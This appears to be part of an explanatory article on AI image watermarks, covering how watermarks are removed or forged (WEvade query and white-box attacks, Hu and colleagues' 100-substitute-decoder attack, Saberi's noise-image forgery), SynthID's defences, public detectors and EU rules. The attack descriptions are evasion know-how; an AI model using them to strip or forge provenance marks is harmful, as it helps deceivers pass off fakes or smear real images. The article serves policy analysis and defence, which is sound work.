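Forging a watermark takes more precision than removing one. An attacker can remove a 30-bit watermark by making the decoder return almost any string, but to forge one for the single-tail detector in the running example, the decoder has to return one of 31,931 strings out of about 1.07 billion. Random damage almost never produces one of those strings, and Jiang, Guo and colleagues found that JPEG compression, which can remove watermarks, did not forge them.

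Forging a watermark with WEvade's white-box attack also requires the provider's string *w* as a target, while removing one does not. This requirement gives the provider only limited protection, because an attacker with the decoder can read *w*, or something close to it, from any genuine marked image. Jiang, Guo and colleagues adapted WEvade's query attack, which doesn't need access to the decoder, to forge ordinary HiDDeN watermarks starting from one genuine marked image. The adapted attack failed against their certified version of HiDDeN at the usual threshold of 0.83.

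Saberi and colleagues forged watermarks without using a decoder or querying a detector. They had the watermarking system mark an image of pure noise, then blended the result faintly into real photographs, which the detectors then flagged. The attack requires a system that will mark images supplied by its users. They worried that someone could use it to attribute obscene pictures to an AI company.

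Defending against removal can make forgery easier. Lowering the threshold can do this, and so can making a watermark survive heavy editing, because it will then also survive edits that change what the picture shows. Someone could paint an offensive detail into a harmless generated image, and the watermark would still link the image to the provider.

Gowal and colleagues trained SynthID to make each watermark depend on its image, so that a watermark copied to another image is unlikely to work. UDH's encoder, by contrast, does not take the image as input, so a forger who isolated the pattern could add it to any picture. Gowal and colleagues also suggest keeping a compact record of every generated image and accepting a watermark as genuine only if the image matches a record.

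### Keeping the decoder secret

Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible. They defend SynthID by arguing that the threat depends on what attackers can access, which Google controls. They compare keeping the encoder and decoder for internal use, offering them to other companies as a service, and publishing them. Internal use gives attackers the least access. Customers of the service can compare the same image with and without its watermark, which makes attacks much easier. Once a provider publishes the decoder, removal is so easy that they consider forgery the more important threat.

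Google keeps the models in its own system secret and aims to make black-box attacks impractical on a large scale. It can limit how many queries a user sends, and it can update the decoder when a new attack appears. The encoder is harder to fix, because images already in circulation keep their old watermarks and any weaknesses in them.

SynthID also differs from the systems in the WEvade experiments because it detects the watermark with a separate score instead of counting matching bits. WEvade's theorems therefore do not apply to it directly, although an attacker with the decoder could still try to lower that score. Gowal and colleagues report detection rates after ordinary edits but no success rates for attacks, so their security argument depends mainly on restricted access.

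In 2023, WEvade's results supported that argument, since its attack with a single substitute decoder almost always failed. A year later, Hu and colleagues produced evidence against it by training up to 100 substitute decoders and looking for one change to the image that misled all of them. They trained the substitutes on DALL-E 2 images, while the target systems had been trained on Stable Diffusion and Midjourney images. The attackers had only no-box access and did not know the target's design or the length of its watermark.

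With 100 substitute models, the attack got more than 85% of watermarked images past HiDDeN detectors, regardless of the target's network design or watermark length. Computing changes separately for each substitute and then averaging them did not work, which helps explain why adding more models had not seemed promising.

Secrecy still made the attack harder. Against the simplest target, Hu and colleagues needed 40 substitutes to evade detection every time, and the largest change per image averaged 0.09, or about 23 brightness levels. Against a more complex network, they needed 60 substitutes and changes of about 36 levels. WEvade needed changes of only about 8 levels to evade HiDDeN with 30 detector queries, though on different images. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack might not work on a watermark unlike any of the substitutes, and recommended that providers develop new designs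 and keep them confidential.

Later results give less reason to rely on secrecy. The winners of "Erasing the Invisible", a 2024 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with little loss of image quality. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reported removing SynthID from all 20 images tested, without access to its decoder. It checked for removal with the verification feature in Google's Gemini assistant.

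## What a watermark can and cannot do as a safeguard

How much removal attacks matter in practice depends on what people expect of the watermark. It can help the public recognise ordinary AI pictures even if some people remove it, but it can't stop deliberate deception if the deceivers can remove it.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, two months after the WEvade paper first appeared, seven companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. Eight more, including Adobe, Nvidia and Stability AI, joined in September. *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a Brookings Institution policy guide (Srinivasan, 2024), quotes the White House's summary of the commitments, which included "robust technical mechanisms to ensure that users know when content is AI generated".

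Jiang and colleagues describe these as commitments "to watermark AI-generated content", which is slightly stronger than what the companies agreed to. The commitments covered sound and pictures but not text, and companies could use watermarks, provenance records such as signed metadata, or both. A company could therefore keep its promise without watermarking anything. The watermark or record had to identify the service or model but did not have to identify the user. The companies also agreed to build tools for checking whether their own systems had produced a given file.

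No company promised a detection rate or listed the attacks its watermark should withstand. The commitments also did not define "robust", so a watermark that survived compression and cropping could satisfy them even if WEvade removed it every time.

### The argument against relying on watermarks

Sceptics point out that anyone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph has a reason to remove its watermark, and that doing so can take little effort and not visibly change the picture. The public may also come to treat a missing watermark as proof that a picture is real. A fake without its watermark would then be more convincing than if watermarks had never existed. The sceptics conclude that watermarking cannot be the main defence against deliberate misuse.

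A detector can have a high average detection rate and still miss every image meant to deceive. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 images that were watermarked when they were generated. Of these, 950 come from honest users and 50 from people who removed the watermark to deceive others. A detector that catches all 950 but none of the 50 has a detection rate of 95% overall and 0% for the deceptive images.

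A removable watermark can still expose deceivers who never try to remove it, and there may be many of them. In July 2026, a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely before fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). That September, a SynthID watermark also exposed a fake picture of Britain's home secretary made with OpenAI's tools, according to Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026).

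Such cases can't show how common this is, because fact-checkers can't count the watermarks that deceivers have removed. In *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the US standards agency NIST says research is still needed on how often malicious users try to remove watermarks and how often they succeed. If 30 of the 50 deceivers in the example never tried to remove the watermark, the detector would catch 60% of the 50.

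Removing a watermark also takes effort, and in January 2024 Srinivasan thought mass evasion unlikely because fooling a learned detector took moderate technical skill. That argument is weaker if one skilled person can package an attack as a tool that others can use without that skill. The European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight reports that internet users have made tools that supposedly remove SynthID watermarks, but this doesn't show that the tools work.

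Evading some deployed systems may require no special tool. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, mentions a Reuters finding that Meta's checker missed cropped versions of fakes from Meta's own generator.

The sceptics are right that a missing mark proves little, but a detected mark can still be strong evidence. Let *p* be the share of AI-generated images among those people check, *d* the share of those AI-generated images that the detector flags, and *f* the false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image is AI-generated is

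$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}\quad\text{if flagged, and}\quad\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}\quad\text{if not.}$$

The table uses invented values, with half of the checked images AI-generated and a false positive rate of 0.01%.

| AI-generated images the detector flags | Chance a flagged image is AI-generated | Chance an unflagged image is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.99% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 99.98% | 33.3% |
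| 5% | 99.8% | 48.7% |

Even when the detector misses 95% of AI-generated images, an image it flags is almost certainly AI-generated. But the absence of a flag lowers the probability that an image is AI-generated only from 50% to 48.7%. Flags are this reliable only if the false positive rate is low. If errors and forged watermarks raised that rate to 1%, a flagged image would have only an 83% probability of being AI-generated, with the same 95% miss rate.

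People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a detected mark. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested Google's Gemini chatbot on a generated picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace. The chatbot described the picture as a real photograph of the two men with Grimace added, but the whole picture was fake.

NIST suggests combining several safeguards for high-risk uses such as election security. Signed metadata from a camera can support the claim that a photograph is real, which a missing AI watermark cannot do. But the signature proves only that the signer vouched for the record, and software inside the camera may already have altered the picture. Someone who removes a watermark can usually remove the metadata too.

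These replies show that watermarks are useful, but they do not disprove the sceptics' conclusion. Srinivasan similarly recommends making evasion harder for all but the most sophisticated actors, but expects watermarks to be of limited use against misinformation during elections or disasters.

### Generators that never mark their images

Even a watermark that nobody could remove would identify only images from generators that apply it. NIST points out that when watermarking runs as a separate step, anyone with the source code can switch it off, usually without retraining the model. A limited amount of further training may also remove a watermark that was built into the model during training.

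If the platform in the example also received 200 images from generators that don't watermark their output, the detector would catch 950 of 1,200 AI-generated images, or 79%. Stronger watermarks could raise that figure only to 83%, because those 200 images would still have no watermark. Using a generator that doesn't add watermarks may also be easier for a deceiver than attacking a watermark. WEvade matters most when the deceiver wants a picture from a particular commercial service, or already has one.

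Companies that watermark their images don't all use the same watermark. Google's detector covers SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and Google has said it will add support for Apple. Someone who gets a negative result there may still need to try Meta's checker and others. Srinivasan proposed a public registry of watermarked models and their detectors to make such searches easier.

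### WEvade's influence on policy

The clearest evidence that WEvade reached policymakers is that NIST's November 2024 overview cites it in a passage on removing image watermarks. Much of that passage, however, concerns diffusion purification, the attack that Saberi and colleagues tested at the University of Maryland. NIST concludes there that researchers have found most current watermarks vulnerable to removal. That conclusion rests on several lines of research, and it is unclear from the citation how much WEvade contributed.

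The Brookings guide reports that Duke University researchers fooled learned watermark detectors with imperceptible pixel changes. The description fits WEvade, though the guide's text doesn't name the paper. Much of the sceptical press coverage drew on the Maryland work instead.

European regulators reached a similar view of watermarks' limits. The introductory clauses of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) acknowledge that no single marking technique is usually enough. They refer to "scientific reports" without naming any, so there is no clear link to WEvade.

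### What European law asks for

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art, so the Act does not require a watermark that nobody can remove.

The code, published on 10 June 2026, describes how companies can meet this duty. Signing it is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), but the law's transparency duties have applied since 2 August. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rules.

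Companies that sign the code generally commit to marking images with both digitally signed metadata, which says whether AI generated or manipulated the image, and an imperceptible watermark in the image itself. The marks should withstand attempts to remove them. A company may use a different method, even a single mark, if it can show regulators that it performs at least as well.

Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may show compliance through their own documented tests, which regulators can review. A company could therefore test HiDDeN only with mild compression and blurring, and report good results for a watermark that WEvade removes almost every time. A regulator would learn more from tests that gave the attacker the same access to the detector as the public has.

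According to the law firm PLMJ, the code also requires signatories to provide a detection tool that is generally free, but limits access to less reliable methods, such as detecting watermarks in plain text, to specialists. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says companies can offer detection as a public standard, as software or through an online service. It expects this to let outside developers automate checks that fact-checkers now make by uploading images to each provider's site.

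A public standard or downloadable program can give attackers white-box access. The second draft of the code came closer than the final version to requiring a public standard. According to the law firm Freshfields, that draft made a publicly readable watermark mandatory for sound, images and video, but the final code lists it as one of several options.

### Public checking and the attacker

On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone. Kohli (2026) described it as a standalone platform for checking content from Google and its partners in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Constantin reports that the site is free and requires an account with Google, OpenAI or Apple. Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos with SynthID, and its checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day.

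Each way of deploying detection that the WEvade paper considered has a counterpart in 2026.

| How the provider deploys detection | Attacker's access | Counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder is in software anyone can run | White-box | Stable Diffusion's public decoder, or downloadable software under the EU code |
| The provider shares the decoder with other companies | White-box if a company leaks it | Possibly some of SynthID's partners |
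| Anyone can use an online checker | Black-box | SynthID Detector since October 2026 |
| Only approved users can use the checker | No-box for everyone else | The early SynthID Detector, introduced in May 2025 |

The second row is uncertain because OpenAI's verification page also checks for SynthID watermarks. It could do so by running a copy of the decoder or by sending files to Google's servers.

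The last row never fully described Google's system, because anyone could already ask Gemini to check an image. Gemini's answers were sometimes unreliable, though. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) found that Gemini first identified an image from a White House post as altered with Google's AI, then in a later test said that Google's AI had not made it. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, reported that Gemini appeared to mix up results for different files in the same conversation. An attack like WEvade's needs consistent answers, so a dedicated website that fixed these errors would help attackers as well as honest users.

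The query version of WEvade needs only a yes-or-no result from the detector, so in principle an attacker could try it on SynthID. The results for HiDDeN do not show how much the attack would damage a SynthID image.

Google could limit the number of checks per account, which the sign-in requirement makes easier. With a limit of 20 a day, the 30-query version of WEvade would take two days for one picture, and the 2,000-query version would take 100 days. An attacker with many accounts could go faster. Looking for unusual traffic would not be enough, because even 2,000 queries are only 0.2% of a million daily requests. The limit would also hinder newsrooms checking hundreds of pictures after a disaster, and the automated tools that IPTC hopes to see. Srinivasan suggested charging for each query, but that conflicts with the EU code's preference for free access.

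A detector could instead look for long runs of nearly identical uploads, which an honest user rarely sends. The provider would then have to keep the uploads or some record of them, but Srinivasan recommends banning detection services from storing submitted files, because people may upload private pictures.

Another option is for the detector to return "uncertain" when the result is close. A 30-bit detector that flags images with at least 26 matching bits could return "uncertain" for 22 to 25. The attacker would then have to reduce the number of matches to 21 to get a clear negative result, which would probably take a larger change to the picture. But about 0.8% of unmarked photographs would also come back as uncertain, because they have 22 to 25 matches by chance. Some deceivers might be satisfied with an uncertain result, since it leaves room to argue that a fake is real. The change would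 hardly affect an attacker who has the decoder, because the white-box attack usually leaves only about 15 matches.

The provider could also restrict detection to approved users again. This would make query attacks much harder, but most people could no longer check a picture themselves and would have to trust the provider or whoever had access. NIST warns that a private detector can become a bottleneck. Secrecy doesn't stop every attack either, since Hu and colleagues evaded detectors they could not query. As a compromise, the provider could keep a second, stricter detector private for investigations. It could catch images that had narrowly passed the public one, but it would also flag more genuine photographs.

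### When the detector flags a real photograph

Two weeks after Google opened its detector to the public, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

The politicians' denials do not prove that all five results were wrong. Someone can edit a picture with an AI feature without realising it, or share a picture that somebody else has edited. Google's "made or edited" result also does not distinguish a fabricated scene from a real photograph with a small correction. The five cases cannot establish an error rate, because Full Fact was looking for problems rather than sampling images at random.

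A false result about a politician's photograph can make an honest person look like a liar, and a few well-known mistakes give dishonest people a reason to dismiss accurate results. If a detector wrongly flags a genuine but embarrassing photograph, the person shown could also use that result to claim that AI made it. NIST raises a more serious version of this problem, in which offenders put AI watermarks on real images of child abuse to make an investigation less likely.

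At Google's scale, even a very low error rate would produce regular mistakes. If a detector checked a million files a day and half of them had no watermark, a false positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag 50 files a day, or about 18,000 a year. The rate could also be much higher for some kinds of photograph than for others, which would not be visible in an average.
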